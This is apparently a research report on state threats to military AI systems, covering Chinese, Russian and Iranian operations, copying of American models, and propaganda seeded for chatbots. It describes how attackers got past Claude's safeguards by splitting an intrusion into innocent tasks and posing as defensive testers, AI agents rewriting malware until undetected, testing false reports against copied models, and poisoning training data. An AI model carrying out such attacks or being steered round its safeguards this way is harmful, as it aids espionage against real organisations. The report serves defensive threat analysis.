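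If the training works, it should make Chinese officers harder to mislead. It should also help them mislead others, because designing a convincing false input for a war game takes much the same skill as designing one for an enemy.

The PLA may struggle to carry out a coordinated attack on data, algorithms and computing power. Morris and colleagues read seven PLA Daily articles on military data from May 2025 and found frank complaints about incompatible hardware and software, data stuck in separate systems and commanders who lacked data skills. *The People's Liberation Army's Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence* (Wang, Lathrop and colleagues, 2026) treats integration as the key to "intelligentization", the PLA's term for rebuilding its forces around AI.

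Lim also describes a political problem. China's leader, Xi Jinping, has removed five of the six members he appointed in 2022 to the Central Military Commission, which commands the armed forces. Frightened officers have good reason to exaggerate their units' readiness, and their reports then become data for Chinese decision-support systems. Lim found no PLA Daily article that made this connection, though the newspaper could hardly have published one. Lim notes that the problem mostly affects systems that rely on human reports. It does little to reduce the threat from decoys and jamming, which don't depend on accurate reports.

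### What the newspaper and the tenders are worth

PLA Daily publishes nothing without institutional approval, so its articles are better evidence of official aims than an American student officer's article is of the Pentagon's. The paper has also returned to the subject for years, which strengthens that evidence somewhat. But the 2020 and 2021 pieces ran on its Military Forum page, where contributors air ideas, and none of this writing is an operational plan.

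Tenders are closer to action than doctrine is. *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026), a study from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), examines more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals that the PLA published in 2023 and 2024. The researchers identified the requests with keyword searches and a language model, used the model to translate them, and then read a large subset themselves.

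Several of the requests would help in attacking a headquarters that relies on AI. One was for a deepfake system that would gather video, audio, images and text in at least ten languages into a "fake sample library", swap faces and heads, and generate whole scenes with sound. Another was for a platform to simulate social engineering (manipulating people into giving away secrets or access). The PLA also wanted a library of algorithms for interfering with communications, and tools to detect and jam satellite signals. An officer trying to keep a false report about Kessary in circulation might want all of these.

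Probasco and colleagues describe no requests for tools to poison an opponent's corpus, hijack its agents or put a backdoor in its models. This absence is striking in such a large collection, but it proves little because the study covers only public documents.

Probasco and colleagues also could not tell which projects had produced anything usable. Many of the contracts were small, with deadlines of three to six months, which suggests they were experiments that the PLA thought might fail. Outsiders will struggle to check the researchers' interpretation, because the requests are no longer online and the study omits references to individual documents.

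Recorded Future (2025) found that a Chinese state-owned defence research institute applied in December 2024 to patent a way of training a military language model on open-source, human, signals, geospatial and technical intelligence. A team that builds such a system will learn how it fails, and some of those faults will also exist in American systems.

Together, the articles and tenders are good evidence that China intends to attack enemy AI and is investing in some of the means to do so, but they do not show that it can corrupt a classified system.

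### Intrusions that ran for years, and one that AI mostly ran

The public record on Chinese state hacking is much fuller. In Statecraft & Strategy's *A Widening Chinese Challenge in Cyberspace* (2026), Amy McAuliffe and James Mulvenon single out May 2023, when the US cybersecurity agency, CISA, issued a warning about Volt Typhoon, a Chinese state-sponsored hacking group. CISA and its partners said in February 2024 that the group had kept access to some networks for at least five years. Its victims included communications, energy, transport and water organisations. The hackers relied largely on tools already installed on the victims' computers, which left little unusual software for defenders to find. The agencies thought these targets made little sense for ordinary espionage and concluded that the group was preparing to disrupt services in a crisis.

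Salt Typhoon, a separate group, broke into telephone companies. By the end of 2024, American officials had counted at least nine US victims. The intruders took call records and got into systems the companies use for court-ordered wiretaps. They also spent much of 2024 inside the network of one state's Army National Guard, according to a Department of Homeland Security memo made public in 2025. The Chinese government denies responsibility for both campaigns.

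Such access helps an attack on a military AI system considerably, though indirectly. An intruder in a telephone network may be unable to read encrypted questions about Kessary, but can still see which offices are exchanging traffic and when it surges. An intruder in a power company may be able to cut the electricity to a data centre. Probasco and colleagues connect cyber operations to "system destruction", a PLA concept of paralysing an enemy by striking its communications, sensors and command systems, all of which a decision-support system depends on.

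The best-known Chinese operation involving AI became public in November 2025, when Anthropic said it had detected the campaign in September and attributed it with high confidence to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The operators used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to target about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and succeeded in a small number of cases.

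Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90 per cent of the work. It mapped networks, looked for weaknesses, wrote attack code, collected passwords and sorted stolen data. The human operators chose the targets and stepped in at perhaps four to six important decisions in each intrusion. They got past Claude's safeguards by breaking the attack into innocent-looking tasks and telling it that it was working for a security company on defensive tests.

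Some outside security specialists were unconvinced, partly because Anthropic had not published the technical traces, such as internet addresses and file signatures, that would let other defenders check its account. They also wondered how the attackers had got so much more out of the model than ordinary users could. Anthropic reported that Claude sometimes invented passwords or presented public information as secret, so people still had to check what it found. The 80 to 90 per cent figure is therefore best read as Anthropic's rough estimate of Claude's share of the work, since no one else outside the operation could see the logs.

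The doubts matter less now because AI-run intrusions have become common. In September 2026 Anthropic reported that the same method had spread to every class of actor it investigated, and that free attack software now reproduces much of it. An intelligence service with plenty of trained hackers can now assign them to the hardest targets and leave the routine work to AI.

### The copying of American models

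Distillation is a legitimate way to train a model when the owner of the original agrees. Anthropic accuses seven labs based in China of running covert distillation campaigns since February 2026, using fake accounts, stolen payment cards and stolen access keys. It gives figures for five of the labs.

| Lab | Exchanges counted | Period in 2026 | Alleged method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Over 151 million | May to July | Made Claude write out its reasoning, then trained Qwen models on it |
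| Moonshot | Over 23 million | May to July | Passed its customers' requests to Claude and kept at least some of the answers |
| DeepSeek | Over 12.1 million | 14 days in July | Relayed selected users' requests and recovered Claude's hidden reasoning |
| Zhipu | Over 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July | Ran captured reasoning back through Claude to clean it for training |
| Xiaomi | Over 400,000 | 20 days in March and April | Replayed its users' sessions through Claude |

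These add up to about 190 million exchanges, but the periods are too different for a fair ranking. DeepSeek's daily rate was more than three times Moonshot's if Moonshot's campaign ran for the full three months. Anthropic competes with these companies, and its counts come from its own records. The report does not show that the PLA ordered any of the copying, but the PLA may benefit anyway, since Probasco and colleagues found tenders for DeepSeek's models.

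The investigation also found that some requests from Moonshot's customers went to Claude when the customers believed they were using Moonshot's Kimi model. One customer, who Anthropic thinks was probably affiliated with the PLA, uploaded surveillance data on a single person and asked whether that person was behaving abnormally. The data included video from hundreds of cameras in Chengdu, some of them outside PLA facilities. A Chinese military user had apparently sent sensitive material to an American company without knowing it. Any headquarters that rents its model could make the same mistake unless it can verify which model is answering.

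In *The Pentagon's AI Edge Is Being Distilled Away*, Elbaum (2026) argues that adversaries do not need to breach the Pentagon's systems because they can extract the logic of the public models on which those systems are built. Most of the article is about China catching up. On one leaderboard, Arena, the gap between the best American and Chinese models shrank from 17 per cent in 2023 to 2.7 per cent in 2026. The argument also raises the possibility that an adversary could practise attacks on a copied model.

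Suppose a PLA unit wants a headquarters to believe that Kessary is open. With a copy of the headquarters' AI model on its own computers, the unit could test thousands of versions of a false report and keep the ones that made the copy answer that Kessary is open. Running these tests on the real service would leave a record with the company that operates it, which might notice and ban the account. The unit could also inspect the copy's internal numbers, which the real service hides, and use them to search automatically for misleading wording.

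The copy may not behave like the original. The campaigns that Anthropic describes mostly targeted coding, reasoning and tool use, and a student model that has picked up those skills may still assess a doubtful news report quite differently from its teacher model. The military may not even be using the teacher model, now that Maven no longer runs on Anthropic's models. Even with a perfect copy, the unit would not know what else was in the corpus, how the search software ranked it or what the agent had permission to do. Elbaum concedes a related point, that a good model gives the military an edge only after successful integration, testing and deployment.

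The practice-target argument is plausible but limited. It applies best to a headquarters that uses a public model almost unchanged and lets it read the open web. The more serious effect of distillation is probably to improve the attacker's own abilities. In Anthropic's research, copying a frontier model could help a student model gain dangerous hacking skills even when the copied exchanges contained little about hacking, and the original's safeguards did not carry over. Anthropic also says that Zhipu deliberately targeted hacking skills. When the safeguards on Anthropic's strongest public model got in the way, Zhipu's staff switched to an older Claude model and to a rival American company's model because they thought those models had weaker safeguards.

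### A profile of China

In peacetime, China has the same reason as the state that holds Kessary to read a headquarters' questions without altering the answers. A crisis over Taiwan, the self-governing island that China claims, would change that. Before any fighting, a false or late assessment could delay an American decision while allowing China to deny involvement. Once fighting began, the PLA would have strong reason to attack sensors, links and data centres. An ordinary headquarters might face an OC4 operation, but one directing the defence of Taiwan could plausibly be among the few targets that justify OC5.

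| Part of the profile | Judgement, December 2026 | Basis | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aims in peacetime | Steal queries, plans and documents, and keep access for later | Observed in telecoms and infrastructure; inferred for AI systems | High for espionage, moderate for AI systems |
| Aims in a Taiwan crisis | Mislead or delay assessments, then cut off data and computing power | Announced in PLA writings; the order is inferred | Moderate |
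| Operational capacity | OC4 routinely, OC5 for a few headquarters | Inferred from RAND's estimates and the length of known intrusions | High for OC4, moderate for OC5 |
| Likely routes: sensors | Decoys, false signatures and jamming | Announced, and practised in exercises | High |
| Likely routes: networks | Telephone and power companies, then partner forces | Observed for the companies; inferred for partner forces | High for the companies, moderate for partner forces |
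| Likely routes: suppliers and text | Data-labelling software, Chinese open-weight models and planted documents | Inferred | Low to moderate |
| Patience | Years | Observed: at least five years in some networks | High |
| Tolerance of exposure | Low for footholds meant for wartime, high once fighting starts | Inferred from the stealth of Volt Typhoon | Moderate |
| Ability to corrupt a classified AI system | Unknown | No public case | Low |

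## Russia: wartime espionage and the seeding of false text for AI to read

Russia has been at full-scale war in Ukraine since February 2022, so its profile can rely less on military writing than China's does and more on what its hackers and propagandists have done. Russian spies steal from the governments and companies that build and use military software, and hackers have repeatedly targeted the soldiers who use Ukraine's battlefield systems. Pro-Russian websites also publish millions of articles a year that hardly anyone reads, possibly for AI models to read instead. The thefts are well documented, but researchers disagree about whether the websites have much effect.

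### GTG-20006

GTG-20006 is Anthropic's name for an espionage group that used Claude at every stage of its operations. The company says its attribution fits public reports that connect GTG-20006 to the group Microsoft calls Midnight Blizzard. The US government links Midnight Blizzard to the SVR, Russia's foreign intelligence service, according to Reuters' *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026). GTG-20006's connection to the SVR depends on both attributions, so a profile should record it as probable.

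Anthropic found more than 20 organisations in the group's plans, reconnaissance and live operations. They included ministries, military intelligence bodies, embassies, think tanks and defence companies, mostly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe. The count includes some that the group may only have scouted, although CyberScoop wrote that the campaign "hit" more than 20 organisations. In the confirmed thefts, the group took mail from at least eight organisations, among them a military education institute, and more than 300,000 national identity records from a government technology authority in North Africa.

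The group was particularly interested in drones. It copied whole mailboxes from at least two makers of drone components and stole the complete software development kit for a drone vision system, which contains the code outside programmers need to build on the product. The hackers spent several days taking the kit apart and learned the system's design, parts and suppliers, and what the company planned to release next.

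The group also broke into at least three companies that run guest Wi-Fi for hotels and redirected guests' traffic to its own servers, where it prepared malware for their phones and laptops. It could identify Ukrainian officials and drone manufacturers by combining hotel records with data from the devices. It secretly linked its own devices to victims' WhatsApp accounts, switched off read receipts and copied conversations in bulk. At least two former senior Ukrainian officials were among the targets.

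The AI agents that rebuilt the group's malware were the most novel part of the operation. They altered a detected program until it was no longer detected, then put the new version on a server ready for use. People stepped in mainly to refine the agents' instructions. In the past, defenders who identified a malicious program could share its signature, a recognisable pattern in the file, and the attacker had to replace its tools. Anthropic argues that AI has shifted this burden back onto defenders, but qualifies the claim with "at least in theory". The case does not show how long the rebuilt versions evaded defenders who were looking for them.

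The case shows that a defence supplier can attract a state intelligence service without running military AI or holding classified documents. A small firm that makes drone cameras has code that an enemy can study for weaknesses. Russian engineers might use the stolen kit to work out which shapes the vision system recognises and test disguises against it, although Anthropic does not report that they did. The thieves can also use the list of parts to choose which company to break into next.

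Suppliers should rely less on software that recognises known malware, and watch for actions that malware must take even after it is rebuilt. For example, a thief who wants a company's mail must copy it, and this group also registered its own devices on victims' networks to keep its access. Suppliers face other attackers too. The Hacker News (2026) summarises Google research that found state hackers, hacktivists and criminals attacking the defence industry, with companies whose technology is used in Ukraine among the main targets.

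### Attempts on Ukraine's battlefield systems

Delta, the nearest Ukrainian equivalent of the Maven Smart System, is a decision-support system that combines reports from drones, satellites, cameras and other sensors into a shared picture for commanders and soldiers. It is the best-documented target of its kind.

The Record's *Military operations software in Ukraine was hit by Russian hackers* describes early attempts to hack Delta. In August 2022, hackers built a fake Delta login page and obtained the data of one user who signed in. In early November, they announced on the hacked Instagram page of Valerii Zaluzhny, then head of Ukraine's armed forces, that they had hacked Delta. They had gained only limited access, but Russian propaganda presented the incident as proof that the system was insecure.

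A second attempt followed in mid-December. Attackers used a Defence Ministry employee's hacked email address to send Delta users instructions to update a security certificate. Anyone who followed the instructions installed two programs that stole documents, emails and browsing data. Ukraine's computer emergency team, CERT-UA, disclosed the attack on 18 December, and the ministry said it had stopped the operation at the preparation stage. The Record first reported a breach, then corrected this to an attempt. CERT-UA attributed the messages to a group it calls UAC-0142, and SecurityWeek described Russia as the likely source.

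The attempts have continued and now focus on phones. According to Breached.company's account of Google's findings, one group used Delta as bait in WhatsApp messages that led to malware. Its Android program collected files and contacts, and may also have collected encrypted data from specialised battlefield apps. Another group disguised spyware as an update for Kropyva, a Ukrainian combat control system.

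In July 2026, CERT-UA reported a campaign by UAC-0145, part of the Sandworm group, which Western governments attribute to the GRU, Russia's military intelligence service. ThaiCERT's *UAC-0145 Hackers Use ClickFix Technique and Fake Applications to Target Users* (2026) describes how the hackers posed as a support account called "Delta_security", warned people that their accounts faced suspension, and then sent them a fake antivirus app. The app took contacts, documents and the phone's location, which an army could use to shell the phone's owner.

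In all these cases the hackers tried to deceive Delta's or Kropyva's users rather than attack the software directly. The known effects are stolen data and one compromised Delta account. No public account shows an intruder changing what Delta displayed to a commander. That remains a reasonable worry, because a hacker with the password of someone allowed to enter reports could presumably enter a false one. The system's checks on unusual behaviour, which The Record mentions, might or might not catch it.

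The Instagram announcement is the closest public example of an attack on trust in reliable output. The hackers had very little access, but they could still tell every Ukrainian soldier that the enemy was inside the system. The attempt seems to have failed, since Ukraine presented Delta at NATO headquarters the following month.

### The Pravda network

The Pravda network is a group of about 150 websites that republish Russian state media, pro-Kremlin influencers and official statements in dozens of languages. It has no connection with the older site Pravda.ru. The network began in April 2022, and Viginum, the French agency that monitors foreign disinformation, exposed it in February 2024. Viginum traced its administration to TigerWeb, an IT company in Russian-occupied Crimea. These details come from *A well-funded Moscow-based global ‘news’ network has infected Western artificial intelligence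 tools* (2025) by NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites.

The network's output is very large compared with its audience. It published an average of 20,273 articles every 48 hours, or roughly 3.6 million a year. One of its English-language sites had 955 visitors a month, while the openly state-run RT.com had about 14.4 million. The network's Telegram channels averaged 43 followers.

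The American Sunlight Project, a non-profit that studies disinformation, proposed in *A Pro-Russia Content Network Foreshadows the Automated Future of Info Ops* (2025) that the network's content might be meant for crawlers, the programs that copy web pages for search engines and AI training collections. It named this tactic "LLM grooming". The sites suit crawlers better than people. Resilience Media notes that they have no search function, poor formatting and unreliable scrolling.

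The one statement of intent comes from John Mark Dougan, an American fugitive who makes propaganda in Moscow. In January 2025 he told a meeting there that by spreading Russian narratives "we can actually change worldwide AI". But Dougan is known for a separate set of fake news sites, so his remark does not show what Pravda's operators want. Automated copying is so cheap that they might do it simply to report impressive numbers to whoever pays them. The grooming theory is plausible, but it rests on an inferred motive.

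*Pravda in the pipeline* (2026), a study by the Atlantic Council's DFRLab, looked for evidence that such text gets into AI training data. The researchers searched Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that many AI developers use for training. The archive held 37 articles from Pravda's English-language site in November 2024 and about 40,000 a year later. The rise is steep, but each monthly release of the archive contains around 2 billion items.

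DFRLab also tested whether Meta's Llama 3.1 had memorised propaganda by giving it the first sentence of a known article and checking whether it produced the rest. The model reproduced almost word for word an RT article about supposed American biological laboratories in Ukraine, which Common Crawl had archived at least 17 times. It did not do the same for Reliable Russian News, a site from another Russian campaign, although Common Crawl had archived nearly 10,000 of the site's pages. Archiving therefore does not guarantee that a page is used in training, since developers first filter the data and remove duplicates. Llama's training data ended in December 2023, too early for the test to show whether Pravda's own articles reach the training data.

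Researchers at New York University's CSMaP showed that the mechanism can work by giving an open model extra training on news scripted by the Chinese state, which made it more favourable to China's leaders and institutions. Some developers already take precautions; *TildeOpen LLM* (2026), for example, describes a language model whose makers removed the Pravda sites from its training data.

### Are chatbots being groomed, or are they short of sources?

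Most tests have asked chatbots about false stories and read the answers. In its March 2025 audit, NewsGuard chose 15 false claims that the Pravda network had spread and asked ten chatbots three questions about each. One question was neutral, one assumed the claim was true, and one tried to make the chatbot produce misinformation. Of the 450 answers, 33.55 per cent repeated the false claim, 48.22 per cent debunked it and 18.22 per cent gave no real answer. Only 56 answers linked to false stories on Pravda sites. Chatbots that repeated a claim without such a link may have picked it up elsewhere, so the 33.55 per cent figure does not measure Pravda's own influence.

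In *LLMs grooming or data voids?* (2025), Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues criticised the audit for using obscure prompts designed to get past chatbots' safeguards and for not publishing all of them. They ran their own test in April 2025 with 13 prompts about Kremlin-linked claims. From both Manchester and Bern, they put each prompt to four chatbots four times, collecting 416 answers in total. Only 5 per cent of the answers supported the false claim. Eight per cent cited a Pravda site, and most of those cast doubt on the claim.

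All 34 citations came from prompts about very specific stories, and none from the three prompts about famous claims that reputable news outlets had already debunked. Alyukov and colleagues concluded that the cause was probably data voids, topics on which few reliable documents exist. A chatbot that searches for an obscure story may find only the propagandist's version.

This conclusion is convincing about where the problem occurs but less so about its cause. A propagandist who wanted to influence chatbots would have most success on subjects that nobody else covers, so deliberate grooming would produce the same pattern. Alyukov and colleagues accept that people can create data voids on purpose. NewsGuard's side has also taken up the idea in *AI and Data Voids* (Sadeghi, 2025), which describes how propaganda exploits gaps in online information. The two sides now differ mainly about intent and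 how often ordinary users will see the results.

Chatbots cite Russian sources more often than they endorse them, and a citation can be harmless if the answer explains what the source is. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a think tank that studies extremism and disinformation, tested four chatbots with 300 prompts in five languages. Nearly one in five answers cited Russian state-controlled outlets, according to The Insider's *Study finds chatbots frequently cite Russian propaganda sources*.

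Four studies from the second half of 2026 give a more current picture. The American broadcaster NPR ran a test with NewsGuard and reported it in *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026). InternetUA's *Дослідження* (2026) reports the results of a study by the British think tank Demos, which examined claims from a sanctioned Russian organisation founded by the late mercenary leader Yevgeny Prigozhin. The Global Disinformation Index (GDI) deliberately asked about data voids for *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026). Princeton researchers Greene and Shapiro conducted by far the largest study, *Are Chatbots Spreading Propaganda?* (2026).

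| Study | Questions | Models | Answers | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NPR and NewsGuard, July | 30, on false stories from Russia, China and Iran | 6 | 180 | About three-quarters debunked the story |
| Demos, in InternetUA, July | On claims from one Russian organisation | 5 | 3,000 | About one in six supported the claim; 52% refuted it |
| GDI, October | On topics covered mainly by pro-Kremlin sites | 2 | 256 | 70% and 71% repeated the claim |
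| Greene and Shapiro, December | 6,000, drawn from Kremlin propaganda and news about Ukraine | 5 | Nearly 90,000 | Under 10% matched Kremlin narratives |

Chatbots have probably improved since NewsGuard's first audit, when fewer than half of the answers debunked the claim, though the comparison is inexact because the 2026 test left out the questions designed to produce misinformation and added stories from China and Iran. The improvement has not been steady. beSpacific's *Chatbots Spread Falsehoods 35% of the Time* (2025) reports that the failure rate in NewsGuard's general audits of false news claims rose from 18 per cent in August 2024 to 35 per cent a year later. Chatbots declined 31 per cent of questions in 2024 and none in 2025. Among the questions they answered, the failure rate rose from about 26 to 35 per cent.

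Greene and Shapiro's result differs from GDI's largely because the two studies chose different questions. Most people who ask about Ukraine ask about things that many reporters have covered, while GDI looked for subjects with little or no mainstream coverage. GDI also counted a claim as repeated even if the chatbot went on to question it. Claude questioned or contradicted 60 per cent of the claims it repeated, and Mistral's model 20 per cent. The share of all answers that presented a contested claim as true works out at about 20 per cent for Claude and 34 per cent for Mistral.

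An intelligence analyst's questions often resemble GDI's more than the public's, because analysts tend to ask about subjects on which good information is scarce. The under-10 per cent figure would therefore understate the risk to a headquarters whose assistant relied on the open web. But the 70 per cent figure may be too high for the whole system, since the Kessary assistant can also read partner reports and classified material. None of these studies tested a military system.

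One of GDI's examples, "Did Russia take control of Volnoye in Ukraine?", is close to a real intelligence question. GDI says Russia did not, but Russia's Defence Ministry announced that it had captured the village, and state media repeated the claim. Mistral's model answered the question eight times, with responses ranging from finding no evidence to stating flatly that Russia had taken the village. Claude repeated the claim but added that every report it found came from Russian state media. An analyst who asked Mistral's model only once could have received either extreme, with no sign that its answers varied so much.

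Blocking known propaganda sites may help less than it seems. When GDI gave Claude a list of 191 sites to exclude, the number of answers whose search results included those sites fell from 30 out of 34 to one. The number of answers that agreed with the false claim did not clearly change. It was 10 in one version of the test and 13 in the other. The sample is small, but the result is consistent with NewsGuard's earlier point that blocking Pravda's sites leaves the original stories in place, because Pravda copies them from other outlets.

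### A profile of Russia

Russian forces have a long tradition of *maskirovka*, or military deception, which includes camouflage, dummy equipment, feints and false reports. On 15 February 2022, nine days before the invasion of Ukraine, Russia's Defence Ministry announced that some units near the border were returning to base. An AI assistant that relied on official statements that day would have reported a withdrawal. This tradition suggests that Russia might back up false text with false physical evidence, for example by placing dummy cranes on the quay at Kessary the week a local website reported the port's reopening. The satellite image would then seem to confirm the article. Agreement between sources is much weaker evidence when one actor could have influenced all of them, so the profile should list which sources Russia can reach. No public case shows Russia combining planted web text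 with decoys to mislead a military AI system, and the claim about Volnoye may have been ordinary boasting.

Russia's aims also depend on its target. From Ukraine, it wants information it can use within hours, such as the location of a soldier's phone, and it has little to lose if Ukraine discovers the attempt. It has more reason to stay hidden and read information inside NATO headquarters, at least until it expects to fight NATO.

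| Part of the profile | Judgement, December 2026 | Basis | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aims against Ukraine | Locate troops, steal messages and drone technology, discredit battlefield software | Observed thefts and propaganda; locating troops is inferred from the spyware | High |
| Aims against NATO forces | Steal plans and supplier data; mislead assessments in a crisis | Observed for theft from governments and suppliers; misleading is inferred | High for theft, moderate for misleading |
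| Operational capacity | OC4 routinely, OC5 for a few targets | Inferred from RAND's estimates and the range of GTG-20006's operations | High for OC4, moderate for OC5 |
| Likely routes: users | Fake logins, false updates and stolen messaging accounts | Observed | High |
| Likely routes: suppliers | Drone component makers, and service companies such as hotel Wi-Fi providers | Observed | High |
| Likely routes: text | False articles on topics with few other sources | Observed in public chatbots; intent to reach AI and use against military systems are inferred | Moderate for public chatbots, low for military systems |
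| Likely routes: sensors | Decoys that support a false report | Inferred from Russian deception practice | Moderate |
| Patience | Years | Observed: the Pravda network since 2022, and attempts on Delta users from 2022 to 2026 | High |
| Tolerance of exposure | High in Ukraine, lower when spying on NATO governments | Inferred from the boast about Delta and the stealth of GTG-20006 | Moderate |
| Ability to corrupt a classified AI system | Unknown | No public case | Low |

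## Iran and North Korea: physical strikes, disruption and infiltration by hired workers

Iran and North Korea have less money and weaker technology industries than China, but both have found ways to target US military computing that require little of either. A threat profile based only on hacking skill would miss these methods. Iran has flown drones into commercial data centres and claimed that the centres served the US military. A North Korean scheme got one of its workers hired, under an American's name, for a US military AI project.

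### Drones over Amazon's data centres

Before dawn on 1 March 2026, the second day of the war with the United States and Israel, Iranian drones hit two data centres in the United Arab Emirates owned by Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business. Amazon reported that drones had "directly struck" both sites and that another had landed near a third site, in Bahrain (Chan, 2026, *Iran’s revenge*). The strikes damaged buildings and cut power, and the water used to fight the fires caused further damage. *Iran’s attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain* (Kahn, 2026) described failures in banking, payments, delivery apps and business software across the region.

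The attack cut off service even for customers who had spread their work across several AWS "availability zones", a common form of backup. AWS divides each region into at least three of these zones, which can take over from one another after a fire or a power cut. All the zones in a region lie within 100 kilometres of each other, so a single raid can reach them all. TeleGeography's *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions* explains that the drones knocked out two of the three Emirati zones and impaired one in Bahrain.

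Repairs took far longer than they do after most software failures. At the end of April, Amazon was still not charging customers in either region, and full recovery could take nearly half a year, according to Tech Newsday's *AWS outage in Middle East to last months after drone strike damage* (2026). Tom's Hardware quotes Amazon's notice that the Emirati region could not "reliably support customer applications", although some work continued normally.

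Fars, an Iranian news agency, said on Telegram that Iran had hit the Bahrain centre deliberately because such centres support the enemy's military and intelligence work. Amazon declined to comment on the claim. A doctoral candidate at Georgia Tech who studies technology and international security accepts that Iran targeted the Emirati sites but is less sure about Bahrain. Amazon said a drone came down nearby, which would fit either a missed attack or an accident.

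Even the Emirati strikes may have had little to do with military computing. Iran fired thousands of missiles and drones at the Emirates and Bahrain, and some of those that got through hit airports and hotels. Iran may have hit data centres because they are easy targets, being large, fragile and usually without air defences, or it may have wanted to punish the Emirates for their ties with Washington. Fars's explanation is better evidence of how Iran wants people to understand the strikes than of why a commander chose those buildings.

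Iran's threats later became more specific. On 31 March the Revolutionary Guard, which runs much of Iran's missile and drone programme, threatened 18 companies that it accused of supplying targeting data for assassinations. They included Google, Microsoft, Oracle, JP Morgan, Tesla and Palantir, which makes Maven. Two days later the Guard claimed it had struck an Oracle data centre in Dubai and "destroyed" Amazon's in Bahrain. bne IntelliNews' *IRGC claims strikes on Oracle and Amazon data centres* (2026) notes that nobody could independently verify either claim.

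The Bahrain claim has some support. The Financial Times reported a drone strike on Amazon's centre there on 1 April, and Nation Thailand's *AWS Bahrain data centre disrupted amid war-linked drone activity* reported that drone activity had already disrupted the Bahrain region twice in March. Only Iranian statements support the Oracle claim.

It is unknown whether any of this affected American military AI. US Central Command was using Claude for planning, targeting support and battlefield simulations, according to The Soufan Center's *AI Integration in Operation Epic Fury and Cascading Effects* (2026). Claude runs on AWS, but the United States requires cloud companies to keep government and military data on American soil or US bases unless it grants special permission. Researchers at the website Just Security knew of no such permission for the Gulf.

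The pace of the war also suggests that the damage was limited. Stanley's figure of 13,000 targets in 38 days covers the weeks when Amazon's Gulf centres were failing, so the strikes on those centres did not stop American targeting, though they could have slowed it.

Iran has disabled data centres with drones, the kind of "hard-kill" attack on computing power that Chinese officers have written about. A missile, apparently American or Israeli, hit a data centre of Iran's Bank Sepah on 11 March. Such strikes don't have to hit the computers. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, points out that destroying some of the cooling equipment can take a whole site offline. If the Kessary headquarters rented its computing near the front, a backup in the next suburb would offer little protection against such strikes.

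### Faster versions of old methods

AI has made Iran's attacks faster without changing their purpose, according to the main finding of *AI Has Enhanced Iran’s Asymmetric Playbook During the 2026 Conflict* (2026), a study of January to June by the threat-intelligence company Recorded Future. Iran still relies on cheap, deniable attacks on a stronger opponent's weak points. Its hackers still steal passwords, send deceptive emails, wipe computers and leak stolen data.

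AI is changing how Iranian state-backed groups prepare their attacks. APT42 gave Google's Gemini a target's biography and asked it to invent a persona the target might reply to. MuddyWater left emojis in the messages its malware prints for programmers, which investigators at the security company Group-IB took as a sign that a model had written parts of the code. The emojis are reasonable evidence of that, but they don't show that MuddyWater's programmers needed the help.

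A group called RedKitten used AI to rush out malware aimed at people documenting Iran's crackdown on protesters in January. The security company HarfangLab found similarities between RedKitten and hackers aligned with the Revolutionary Guard. It concluded that AI had not made up for the group's haste and shallow technical understanding.

Iran's drones may not have used AI at all. Between 28 February and 1 June 2026, no public examination of a downed Iranian drone identified AI parts. However, Ukrainian specialists found an AI module in an Iranian-designed drone that Russia had used in 2025, and Russia has reportedly supplied drone technology to Iran since. Internet blackouts in Iran limit what outsiders can see, so the finding that doctrine has not changed applies only to the operations they could observe.

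Iran carries out many of its cyberattacks under the names of supposed activist groups. Recorded Future thinks one of these, Ababil of Minab, probably belongs to Iran's intelligence ministry. Its name refers to Minab, the town where the American missile hit the girls' school. In April the group attacked Vyncs, an American vehicle-tracking service, after using ChatGPT to refine a script that deleted databases. It had earlier claimed attacks on public transport in Los Angeles and Florida. Another group, Cyber Isnaad Front, is linked to the sabotage of an Israeli industrial refrigeration system in May.

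The names let Iran deny responsibility, and they can also make a defender's profiles inaccurate. An analyst who files Ababil of Minab under "hacktivists" might expect the group to have a small budget and lose interest quickly, when it may be backed by a ministry. A separate entry for the name should refer to Iran's profile and include a confidence rating for the link.

Fake activist groups are also useful for undermining trust. Attack Alarm, a Hebrew-language account that used to pose as an Israeli missile-warning service, now repeats claims by Cyber Isnaad Front and other fake activist groups. If one of these groups announced that it had poisoned the Kessary corpus, a network of accounts would be ready to spread the claim.

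### Using a commercial model to find American ships

Anthropic's September report describes a case similar to Iran's reported use of commercial AI to find US bases, except that the targets were ships. An actor linked to Iran used Claude to gather public information about American naval forces in the region and turn it into targeting handbooks. The material included transponder codes for ships and aircraft, scripts for searching commercial satellite images, a list of public websites that reveal naval movements, and a roster of American personnel taken from the captions of public military photographs.

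Claude helped the actor build software to collect this information, and it catalogued known flaws in satellite terminals and other equipment used on ships. Anthropic banned the account and told the authorities. Anthropic does not report that anyone used the handbooks in an attack, and it says only that the actor had links to Iran. The same account was designing parts of a surveillance system for the Iranian state, which makes it more likely that the customer was a state.

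None of the information was secret. Anthropic's red team, which tests what the company's models can do, says that the data needed to locate individuals is also often free or cheap, and that the expensive part has been the labour of searching and cross-checking it. A commercial model reduces that labour for a country with few analysts to spare.

One item, a list of websites that reveal naval movements, could also help in an attack on a military AI system, because an opponent's retrieval system might draw on the same sites. An actor who wanted to hide a ship, or invent one, would know where to plant false reports. There is no evidence that this actor tried to do so.

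### Fake war footage in a system that reads open sources

On 1 March, Iran claimed to have hit the aircraft carrier USS Abraham Lincoln. An AI-generated video of the ship in flames, with jets falling into the sea, spread at the same time. Other fakes in the first two weeks showed captured American special forces, missiles striking Tel Aviv and, in satellite images, damage to a US base in Bahrain. Recorded Future considers this kind of propaganda the clearest benefit Iran gets from AI, though it is often unclear whether the state made a particular video or only spread it.

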